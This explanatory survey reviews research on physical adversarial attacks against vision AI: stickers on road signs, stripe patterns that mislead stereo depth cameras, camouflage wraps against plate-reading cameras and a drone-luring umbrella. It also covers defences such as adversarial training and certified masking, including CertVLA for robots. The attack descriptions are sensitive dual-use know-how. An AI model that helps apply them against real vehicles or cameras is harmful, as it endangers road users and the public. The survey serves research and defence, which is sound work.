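Many new cars have a camera that reads road signs and shows them to the driver. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) showed that stickers could stop research models from detecting stop signs, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how widely such results apply.

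Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. They tested the 2018 stickers and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). All three had transferred between research models, at an average rate of 51.6%. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and confirmed that they worked about as well as reported, or better.

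The team made each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Not every car reads both signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

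Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were against the stop sign on C2. One used the 2018 stickers, whose original transfer rate was only 18.9%, so a commercial product can be easier to fool than a research model. FTE, which had earlier fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four.

Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The evidence for the overall pattern, 84 failures in 90 runs, is much stronger. The test covers less of the market than Wang and colleagues suggest. They say it generalises to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold that year by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

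### Signs that a car remembers

The team also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still registered the sign every time. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas ordinary tracking software keeps an object for about three seconds at most.

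Memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign on its way past, and the attack succeeds at chance $j$ with probability $f_j$. Someone who wants to hide a real sign must succeed every time, while someone who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

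If a road-sign reader has five chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 80% of the time at each chance must work all five times, which happens only 33% of the time. A false sign needs to be detected only once, so one that works 20% of the time at each chance succeeds 67% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied this formula to outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, each on the model it was designed for:

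| Attack | Average success, 0–30 m | Success in the worst 5 m stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The usual average success rate obscures the stretches where a sign-hiding attack is weak, and a car that remembers signs needs only one such stretch to detect the sign. Accounting for memory therefore lowers the estimated success rate for hiding signs. It raises the estimate for fake signs, because the car has to detect a fake only once. When SIB's two kinds of attack had to transfer to unfamiliar models, the estimate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

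The formula assumes that the chances are independent, but a print that fails at 20 metres because of glare may well fail at 15 metres for the same reason. Successes can cluster too, so the true rate for hiding attacks is probably somewhat higher than the estimate.

Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on real cars, but their own results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. C1 resisted every attack without such memory, and C2, the only car fooled, has it. The attacks probably failed in large part because they transfer poorly to unfamiliar models. The low speed may also have helped the cars. A car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it had far more chances to detect the sign.

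### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some cars, drones and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{\delta}$$

where $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $\delta$ the shift in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, a fence 10 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. But if the fence has identical bars that appear every 10 pixels, the software may match a bar with its neighbour. The shift then comes out as 40 or 20 pixels, and the fence seems to be 7.5 or 15 metres away.

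Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi tested several sensors, matching algorithms and AI models and found this weakness in all of them, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A small pattern in the right place can be enough to exploit it. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

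The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates, so the projected checkerboard counts only as a demonstration. The explanation is still convincing, because the ambiguity comes from the geometry of matching and doesn't depend on one network's weights. This kind of attack therefore relies less on transfer than the umbrella or the stickers do. Rampazzi points out that the same error can also happen by accident, since fences and other regularly spaced objects are common. Her team changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, and also modified the AI models.

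*DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture worked poorly in the physical world. Adding regular gaps to form stripes made it much more effective, even against the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports that textures covering a whole vehicle have little effect unless the optimisation keeps the two cameras' views consistent with each other.

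### A wrapped Toyota and a roadside camera

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. In a project called noRecognition, security specialist Bill Swearingen designs printed patterns for clothes and cars that are meant to confuse these cameras. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that a Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of the patterns passed a demonstration at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas.

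Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, got a weaker result with a Yaris and a Flock camera. Carscoops (2026) reports that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped car was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. Swearingen says that the camera doesn't save a picture if its confidence is below 75%, though this threshold is his claim rather than a measurement. If he is right, a wrap would only need to push the score below that level.

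Neither demonstration was a controlled test with a known number of passes, so we can't tell from them how often the wrap works. The second agrees better with the full-size Peugeot test, where camouflage made detectors miss a real car only slightly more often.

### Is the threat proven or overstated?

UC Irvine (2026) described FlyTrap as a critical security vulnerability in drones that follow people, with possible consequences for public safety, border security and privacy. The test flights largely justify calling it a critical vulnerability in these products, but they don't show how often the attack would work for an untrained person, at other angles or in bad weather. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) describes about a year of experiments in various outdoor settings and says the umbrella works in different weather and light, but the reported success rates on commercial drones aren't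 broken down by weather or light.

Sceptics argue that real vehicles have other safeguards. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writes that a self-driving car that misses a covered stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. This is reasonable for hidden signs, though he does not test it. The argument is weaker when the attack itself makes the car brake, as a false distance could, or when a drone's controller relies on a single tracking box.

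The strongest evidence for each view comes from the same laboratory, and several researchers, including Xie and Wang, worked on both the drone study and the sign study. The two results are compatible because the control loop tends to make attacks harder on cars and easier on drones. A car's sign reader keeps getting new chances to detect the sign, and one success can undo the attack. A drone that follows the false box gets closer to the umbrella, which makes the pattern larger and clearer in the next frame.

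The sign study supports a narrow version of the sceptical view, that three attacks published between 2018 and 2022 rarely hide signs from current cars. It did not test newer methods that optimise one pattern on several detectors to improve transfer. It also did not test false signs on the four cars, although its calculation suggests that memory would make it easier to fool a car with a false sign than to hide a real one.

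## Training detectors on patches and textures

A defender can also use adversarial training to change the detector instead of the images. The adversarially trained detector tested on clothing had been trained only against faint noise, and an outfit optimised against it hid the wearer most of the time. In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained detectors on images that look more like physical attacks.

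### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a training image and $y$ its correct boxes and labels. The attacker's change is $\delta$, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. The inner part uses the gradient steps of an ordinary attack to search for the change that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. Training against adversarial viewpoints has the same structure, with camera positions in place of $\delta$.

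The detector mainly learns to withstand the kind of change that the inner search covers. With $\epsilon = 4/255$, the search moves every colour value in the image by at most 4 levels. A printed patch does nearly the opposite, since it leaves most of the picture as it was but can turn a white pixel black. To train on patches, the defender limits the change to a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and raises the limit from $\epsilon$ to a much larger $\beta$. The inner part becomes

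$$\max_{\lVert \delta_p \odot M \rVert_\infty \le \beta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p \odot M),\, y\big)$$

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested noise training against patterned glasses that fool face recognition and stickers that fool stop-sign classifiers. It helped somewhat in certain settings and hardly at all in others. Training on an abstract version of a physical attack, with one optimised patch per image, made the classifiers significantly more robust.

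That approach takes a lot of computation for detectors, because a street scene contains many objects and each needs its own patch in a harmful position. One early method tries $t$ positions in each of $k$ steps, so $n$ objects require $n \times k \times (1+t)$ passes through the network. With 5 people, 10 steps and 4 positions, a single weight update requires 250 passes.

### PBCAT: strong changes in a few places, faint ones everywhere

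*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to one pass. For about half of the objects in each training image, the program chooses a square at a random position near the middle of the object's box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to locate the box from the patch. The program divides the square into 64 cells and calculates the average size of the loss gradient in each. It keeps the 32 cells with the largest averages, where a change affects the loss most.

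The 32 cells together cover the same area as the standard patch in attacks on person detectors. Each colour value in the cells can change by up to 64 levels out of 255. The program then adds noise of at most 4 levels to the whole image.

A single backward pass gives the gradients with respect to both the weights and the pixels, so the program updates the detector and the attack together. It repeats each batch of images eight times, carrying the attack over from one repeat to the next, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data set.

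Li and colleagues added the noise to make the detector resist textures that cover a whole person, because larger patches didn't achieve this. In a version with 16 cells, doubling the square's width reduced average precision (AP) against AdvTexture, the repeating clothing pattern, from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a large, strong patch leaves too little of the object for the detector to learn from. Faint noise can cover the whole person without hiding them, and it reaches every place where an unknown attack might appear. Earlier work had also found that noise training helps against several kinds of attack.

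To test this, they optimised patches and rendered outfits on each defended detector. Neither kind of outfit was part of PBCAT's training. These are the AP scores for Faster R-CNN:

| Defence | Photographs without attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Noise training | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
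| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

On AdvTexture, PBCAT beats noise training, the best earlier defence, by 29.7 percentage points, and it beats the image and feature defences by more. It lowered AP on photographs without an attack by 0.8 points. Training took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 for noise training. PBCAT also starts from a backbone (the part of the detector that extracts features) already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Because no such backbone was available for YOLO detectors, Li and colleagues left them out.

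The ablation experiments don't quite fit the explanation. Training with patches alone gave an AP of 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT, the camouflage outfit. Combining plain square patches with noise raised these to 24.9% and 19.5%, still worse than noise training without patches. The large gain appeared only when the program chose the cells by gradient. With 32 cells chosen at random, AP against AdvTexture was 14.2%. The position of the strong changes therefore seems to matter at least as much as the mixture of strong and faint ones.

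The AdvTexture result is also sensitive to the fraction of cells kept. Keeping 30% of the cells instead of half lowered it to 43.7%, and keeping 70% lowered it to 19.0%. Li and colleagues apparently chose half after comparing results on the same attacks that appear in the main table. If so, the outfits were new to the detector but had influenced the design of its training, and a texture that had no such influence might be more effective against it.

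Results on other detectors were similar. A PBCAT-trained FCOS kept an AP of 55.1% against AdvTexture but only 26.0% against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, a transformer, showed the reverse pattern, with 16.8% against AdvTexture and 56.8% against AdvCaT. These are large improvements on noise training, which left DN-DETR at 0.0% and 0.1%, but one of the textures still worked well against each detector.

A common complaint about this kind of training is that its protection is uneven. *TRACE*, a fine-tuning method for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, is based on the observation that conventional adversarial training often overfits to specific patches. It tries to stop the detector from relying on incidental properties of a patch, such as location, rotation and brightness.

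### Blurring by frequency

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PBCAT, published Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which blurs suspicious areas of an image before it reaches a noise-trained detector. Unlike LGS, which compares only neighbouring pixels, ASD also detects coarser patterns.

It converts the image to greyscale and applies a wavelet transform, which separates fine detail from broad shapes while recording where each occurs. For every block of four pixels, with brightness $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, the transform calculates

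$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d), \quad D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

$A$ keeps the block's overall brightness, and the other three numbers measure its contrast from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. Repeating the calculation on the $A$ values measures contrast between areas two pixels wide, and a third round measures it between areas four pixels wide. At each level $i$, ASD combines the three contrasts into one strength, averages it with neighbouring strengths, and blurs the area if the result exceeds $0.17 \times 2^{i-1}$.

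For example, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 have a strength of 0.2 at the first level, so ASD blurs them. Stripes that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 have a strength of 0.1, so ASD leaves them unchanged.

At the coarser levels, the outline of a distant person can look like a suspicious pattern, and blurring it could erase the person. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of each image, one unblurred and three blurred using increasing numbers of levels, and merges the boxes. This raises the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

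ASD depends heavily on adversarial training. The next table shows Faster R-CNN's AP when the attacker optimises against whichever defence is in place. AdvTshirt, a patch for the front of a shirt, covers more of the person than AdvPatch does.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD alone | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Noise training alone | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
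| Both | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The two parts are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. An attacker can avoid the blur by using a low-contrast pattern, but noise training should make the detector resistant to faint changes. The adaptive tests on AdvPatch support this. Zhang and colleagues attacked the system end to end, added a penalty for contrast that ASD would detect, and restricted the patch to a narrow range of brightness. When ASD was used alone, the narrow range worked best, reducing AP to 58.8%. With noise training added, no version of the attack reduced AP below 88.0%.

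The combination averaged 68.7% over all four attacks, 21.7 points more than the best earlier defence attached to the same noise-trained detector. The benefit was smaller on YOLOv8. The combination averaged 57.8% there, about 10 points more than noise training alone, and added less than 2 points against AdvCaT.

The theoretical argument for the combination has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the change in strength at level $i$ is at most $2^i\epsilon$. They infer that a pattern with little contrast must also change the pixels only slightly, but this is the converse and doesn't follow. Dyeing a white shirt black changes every pixel on it a lot but creates contrast only at the edges. ASD also works in greyscale, so it can't detect the contrast between a red area and an equally bright green one.

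An attacker could therefore avoid the blur by using wide blocks of colour, or colours of equal brightness, and so make changes far stronger than the noise in training. The penalty-based attack might have found such patterns, but Zhang and colleagues compare their adaptive attacks in detail only for AdvPatch. The weakest result in the combined row is for AdvCaT, whose four camouflage colours limit its contrast.

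They also ran ASD on videos of people in printed AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, with 192 frames per design. The combined defence reached 100% AP on both. This was an easy test, since the clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector. Noise training alone reached 99.0% and 100%. PBCAT's physical test also used videos of these older designs, and the detector found the wearer in most frames.

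### Mistaking the pattern for a person

Adversarial training can teach a detector to treat adversarial textures as evidence of a person if the training images show those textures only on people. The detector can then find someone wearing an adversarial shirt without learning to recognize people despite the print, and it may also report a person when the shirt is hanging on a washing line.

In *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors report a person when shown a texture that nobody is wearing. Detectors trained with AT-Mix, a form of adversarial training, had a false-alarm rate of 46.9%. Their method, InsCAT, reduced it to 7.3%.

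InsCAT trains the detector on three kinds of input: a person under attack, the same person without the attack, and the texture alone. The detector learns to produce similar latent features for the two pictures of the person and clearly different ones for the texture. It therefore can't treat the texture by itself as evidence and has to rely on what the two pictures have in common. The method also keeps generating new attacks during training so that the detector doesn't just adapt to a fixed set.

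Removing the shortcut didn't make the detector easier to fool. On driving scenes with rendered textures, InsCAT's average AP under attack was 82.3%, 11.1 points above the strongest competing method. In physical tests with printed garments, the false-alarm rate was 1.8% and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6%. Huang and colleagues describe the eight test textures as independently generated, which makes them a good test of unfamiliar patterns but suggests that nobody optimised them against the finished InsCAT detector.

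PBCAT could have the same weakness. Its strong patches appear only on objects, never on an empty wall or road, so in training a visible adversarial pattern always means there is something to detect. Placing the patches at random hides the exact edges of the box, but a patch still reveals that a box exists. Li and colleagues don't report any test with textures alone. If the detector does mistake a texture for a person, an attacker could stop a car that brakes for pedestrians by hanging up printed cloth.

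### Random patches on cars seen from above

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) took a similar shortcut in *ARMOR*, where they trained detectors to find cars from above with very little data. Their main set had 780 labelled training images from a camera overlooking a side street. Adversarial training was highly unstable with so few images, so they used random patches instead of searching for the worst one.

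ARMOR first trains the detector normally on the local images, then blacks out everything outside the cars' boxes and pastes a square of random pixels onto each car. The black background forces the detector to use the car itself, and the squares train it to detect cars with part of the roof covered. But at this stage the detector also learned to treat anything that wasn't black as a car, and its AP on complete images without an attack fell from 100% to 64%. A final round of training on a mix of complete and blacked-out images restored it to 100%.

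Most of the robustness came from the black backgrounds. Wang and colleagues measured the detector's average confidence in each car, for which the usual detection threshold is 0.5. Against patches optimised on the defended model, random squares raised this confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and the phase with black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. The full method reached 0.62.

For the physical test, they printed a patch and stuck it to the roof of a real car. They also filmed palm-sized toy cars moving fast enough to blur. The table shows average confidence:

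| Test | Undefended | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Real car, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars in motion, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars in motion, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The result on the real car is a clear improvement, but the toy cars show that ARMOR can lower a detector's confidence on unattacked cars in conditions missing from its training. The printed patches were made to fool the undefended detector, by an attacker who knew nothing about ARMOR. Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, but only in digital images. The strongest of these attacks reduced confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold. All the tests used flat patches, so they don't show how ARMOR would handle a car camouflaged all over.

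### Textures optimised on the trained detector

PBCAT and ASD were tested on outfits optimised against the defended detector, which is a much harder test than old videos. However, both outfits restrict the attacker, because AdvTexture has to repeat like wallpaper and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage. Zhang and colleagues had earlier optimised a clothing texture with neither restriction against a noise-trained Faster R-CNN, and it reduced the detector's AP to 5.97%. The same type of detector kept an AP of about 30% against AdvTexture and 40% against AdvCaT.

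The restrictions therefore kept the defended detector's AP some 25 to 35 points higher. If PBCAT lost as much without them, its AP would fall to between about 23% and 36%. This is a rough guess, because PBCAT might withstand the unconstrained texture better or worse than noise training does. Neither the PBCAT paper nor the ASD paper reports a result against it. The ASD paper justifies its choice of attacks by stating that no unconstrained texture attack exists, although its lead researcher had published this one six months earlier. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored all three clothing attacks and both defences, so the group should be able to run the missing test fairly easily.

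The gains are more reliable against attackers who don't know about the defence. PBCAT had an AP of 90.9% against T-SEA patches made for the undefended detector, which scored 31.7%. But noise training already does well against uninformed attackers, as the videos show, so the value of the newer methods depends on how well they resist informed ones. Li's and Zhang's teams have both published their code, which an attacker could use to optimise an outfit against their detectors before printing anything.

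## Masking with a guarantee: certified patch defences

Somebody may still find a texture that defeats PBCAT and ASD. A certified defence, by contrast, comes with a proof that no attack in a limited set can change the output. Chiang, Ni and colleagues introduced the first certified defence against patches in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), after finding that simple white-box attacks easily broke most defences that clean the image. Their defence calculated how much a patch could change every neuron's activation, which took too much computation for large images. Most later designs either hide parts of the image or limit how much of it feeds into each part of the network.

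### What the certificate promises

The best-known masking method is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). It works with any image classifier, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still treats it as the best certified defence for single-label images.

In the standard setting, the attacker knows every detail of the defence and can replace one square region anywhere in the image with any pattern. The defender assumes that the square is no wider than a stated number of pixels and that the rest of the image is unaltered. These assumptions do not restrict what the square contains, so the proof covers every pattern, including those from adaptive attacks.

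PatchCleanser tests whether the guarantee holds for each image in a labelled dataset, and the share that passes is the certified accuracy. On ImageNet, 62.1% of images passed for a patch covering 2% of the image, so no such patch could make the defended classifier mislabel them. The other 37.9% have no guarantee, though many may resist real attacks. Accuracy on unattacked images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence.

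### Double masking, step by step

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser uses a set of blank squares, usually 36 in a grid of 6 by 6. They overlap enough that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

1. It makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and classifies them all. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
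2. If they disagree, it looks at each mask whose label differs from the majority. It adds every mask in the set as a second mask and classifies the results. If all of these agree with the label from the first mask alone, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". Most single masks leave that label unchanged, but the mask that covers the sticker gives "stop", and another happens to give "yield". When the defence adds second masks to the "yield" copy, one of them covers the sticker and changes the label to "stop", so the defence rejects "yield". The "stop" copy no longer contains any of the sticker, so if the classifier can recognise the sign under any two masks, every second mask gives "stop" again and the defence returns the right answer.

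### Why agreement over all pairs is enough

An image $x$ with the correct label $y$ gets a certificate if the classifier $F$ is right under every pair of masks from the set $\mathcal{M}$:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means applying a mask. The two masks can be the same, so 36 masks give 666 pairs. The defender checks them on the clean image.

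Now let $x'$ be the same image with a patch, and let $m^*$ be the mask that covers it. Once $m^*$ is in place, the attacked and clean images are identical. The defence can return a label in three ways, and none of them can give a wrong one:

- **All the labels agree in step 1.** One of them comes from $m^*$ and is correct, so they are all correct.
- **A minority label passes step 2.** One of the second masks was $m^*$, which gave the correct label. The minority label agreed with it, so it is correct too.
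- **The majority label wins in step 3.** If it were wrong, the correct label from $m^*$ would have been in the minority. It would have passed step 2, because every second mask also gives the correct label, and the defence would never have reached step 3.

### How large the masks have to be

Take an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions along each axis. The patch can start at $n-p+1$ different pixels, and the masks share these between them, so neighbouring masks are $s$ pixels apart:

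$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The worst case sets the mask width $m$. In that case, the patch starts one pixel before the next mask, which is $s-1$ pixels into the current one, so the current mask must extend another $p$ pixels to cover it.

For a 224-pixel image, six positions and a 32-pixel patch, there are 193 starting pixels. Dividing by six and rounding up gives $s = 33$, so the masks are $32 + 33 - 1 = 64$ pixels wide. For a texture 150 pixels wide, there are only 75 starting pixels, $s$ is 13 and the masks are 162 pixels wide. The table adds two sizes in between, with PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet where it is available:

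| Patch width | Mask width | Share of image under one mask | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 8% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 90 pixels | 16% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 130 pixels | 34% | 20.5% |
| 150 pixels | 162 pixels | 52% | not given |

A 162-pixel mask covers the central 100 by 100 pixels of the image in all 36 positions. Two such masks in opposite corners leave only two 62-pixel squares visible, or 15% of the image, and the classifier would have to label the image correctly from those squares to certify it. The 112-pixel patch covers a quarter of the image, and *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) concludes that PatchCleanser can hardly certify anything larger. With masks made for a 192-pixel patch, even accuracy on unattacked images fell to 0.1%.

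More masks or better-fitting ones wouldn't solve this, because the proof requires a mask that covers the whole attack. If the attack is an outfit or a car's paint, that mask also covers nearly all of the person or the car, so the classifier could be right only by guessing from the background. It might answer "car" because it sees a road, but it would give the same answer if no car were there.

Detectors have the same difficulty, even with ObjectSeeker, a certified masking defence against patches that hide objects. ObjectSeeker doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape in advance.

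### When a small mask hides what matters

A mask can cause a classifier to make errors even when it covers only part of the object. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran PatchCleanser on German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. It certified only 1.7% of the images with a small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. On the small network, a mask at the border caused an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks caused one of 50% to 59% because it hid the digits or the symbol, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified.

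Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, favouring central ones. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while the defended networks' accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The proof still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained. The training works if the visible parts of the sign contain enough clues to identify it, which is unlikely when the mask covers the whole sign.

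### Small receptive fields

The other main approach changes the network. Each latent feature depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this region is 483 pixels wide, larger than the usual image, so one small patch can influence most features. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses networks with much smaller receptive fields, for example 17 pixels wide. A patch can then affect only a few features, so an attacker must give those features extreme values to outweigh all the others. PatchGuard looks for such values and removes them before adding up the evidence for each label. An attacker who keeps the values moderate escapes removal but has too little influence to change a certified result.

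This guarantee also weakens as the attacked area grows. If 17-pixel fields start every 8 pixels, a 224-pixel image has 676 fields (26 by 26). A 32-pixel patch touches at most 36 of them, about 5%. A 150-pixel texture can touch up to 441, about 65%, which leaves the clean features in the minority.

Small receptive fields also make it harder to recognise objects. For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, PatchGuard's best version had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%, both far below PatchCleanser's. But PatchGuard is much faster, taking 44 milliseconds per image compared with 672 for PatchCleanser with 36 masks.

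### Certificates during an attack

PatchCleanser's certificate describes how the defence would perform on a known clean image, so a car can't use it to check whether the sign in front of it is safe to trust. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that if a patch changes the classifier's label for a certified image, the attacked image can't pass the same certification test. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which conflicts with the label the attacked image gets without a mask.

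MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks. It recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the ImageNet images that a 16-pixel patch had caused the classifier to mislabel. *PatchCURE* (2023), which can save time by applying double masking to latent features, certified none of them. But MRCert's certified accuracy on clean images was lower, at 57.8% against PatchCURE's 63.5%.

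### CertVLA: from labels to movements

A robot also needs its certificate while it is operating. *CertVLA*, published in August 2026, adapts double masking to vision-language-action (VLA) models. These models rarely output exactly the same movement for two masked images, so the method has to define how much the movements can differ.

It first records how much each pair of masks changes the robot's movements when there is no attack. The normal range $Q_{i,j}$ for masks $i$ and $j$ is the 95th percentile of these changes. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score for one attempt at a task is

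$$S = \max_q \; \min_i \; \max_j \; \frac{d(A_{q,i,j},\, A_{q,i})}{Q_{i,j}}$$

Here $A_{q,i}$ is the movement the model predicts at decision $q$ with mask $i$, $A_{q,i,j}$ is the movement it predicts with mask $j$ added, and $d$ is the difference between them. From right to left, the formula takes the worst second mask, the best first mask and the hardest decision of the attempt. CertVLA sets its threshold $\tau$ so that a new clean attempt stays within it at least half of the time. Up to half of clean attempts may therefore go uncertified. A looser threshold would certify more of them but allow larger deviations.

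At each decision, the robot looks for a first mask for which adding any second mask changes the predicted movement by no more than the threshold, then makes the movement predicted with the first mask alone. One of the second masks must cover the patch, so this movement is provably close to one the model would have predicted with the patch hidden, even if the first mask left it visible. This is a weaker guarantee than a correct label, which is why two masks are enough during an attack.

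The certificate covers the whole attempt if every decision passes, even if the patch moves between decisions. If any decision fails, the robot continues with the best movement it found, but the attempt is no longer certified. A certificate for the whole attempt proves that the robot completes the task only if we assume that movements this close to the attack-free ones always lead to success.

The proof allows one altered region in each camera view, and the robots used an external camera and one on the wrist. In its comparison of settings, *CertVLA* uses patches 38 pixels wide, or 2.9% of a 224-pixel image. Success rates fell as the patch or the masks grew. These are the averages on the simulated LIBERO tasks, where "certified" means that the robot succeeded and every decision passed:

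| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (retrained with masks) | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| $\pi_0$ | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

The textures came from the Tex3D attack, which reduced the same models' success rates to between 12% and 31% in its own tests. The defence therefore seems to work well on textured objects that are small enough in the image. OpenVLA's result is hard to compare because the retrained model succeeded more often under a patch attack than the ordinary model's 75.9% with unaltered objects in Tex3D's tests.

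The size limit could be a problem for the wrist camera. As the gripper approaches a painted bowl, the bowl fills more of the picture and may exceed the limit just before the grasp, when Tex3D's attack does the most damage. CertVLA doesn't locate the attack, so it can't detect this and could issue a certificate whose assumption no longer holds.

The test on a real robot used $\pi_{0.5}$, a printed patch and only ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded nine times without the patch, four times with the patch alone and six times with both the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes had a certificate. The two extra successes with the defence could easily be due to chance, and there was no physical test with textures.

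*CertVLA*'s main text gives no figure for the delay, but its algorithm runs the model many times for each decision. With a grid of 8 by 8 masks, it needs at least 66 runs if the first mask passes and up to 4,161 if none does, though the program abandons a mask as soon as that mask fails. OpenVLA took roughly a quarter of a second per decision in the tests of RECLAIM, the attention-based defence. At that speed, 66 runs in sequence would take about 18 seconds. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but require more hardware.

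### What a guarantee against small patches is worth

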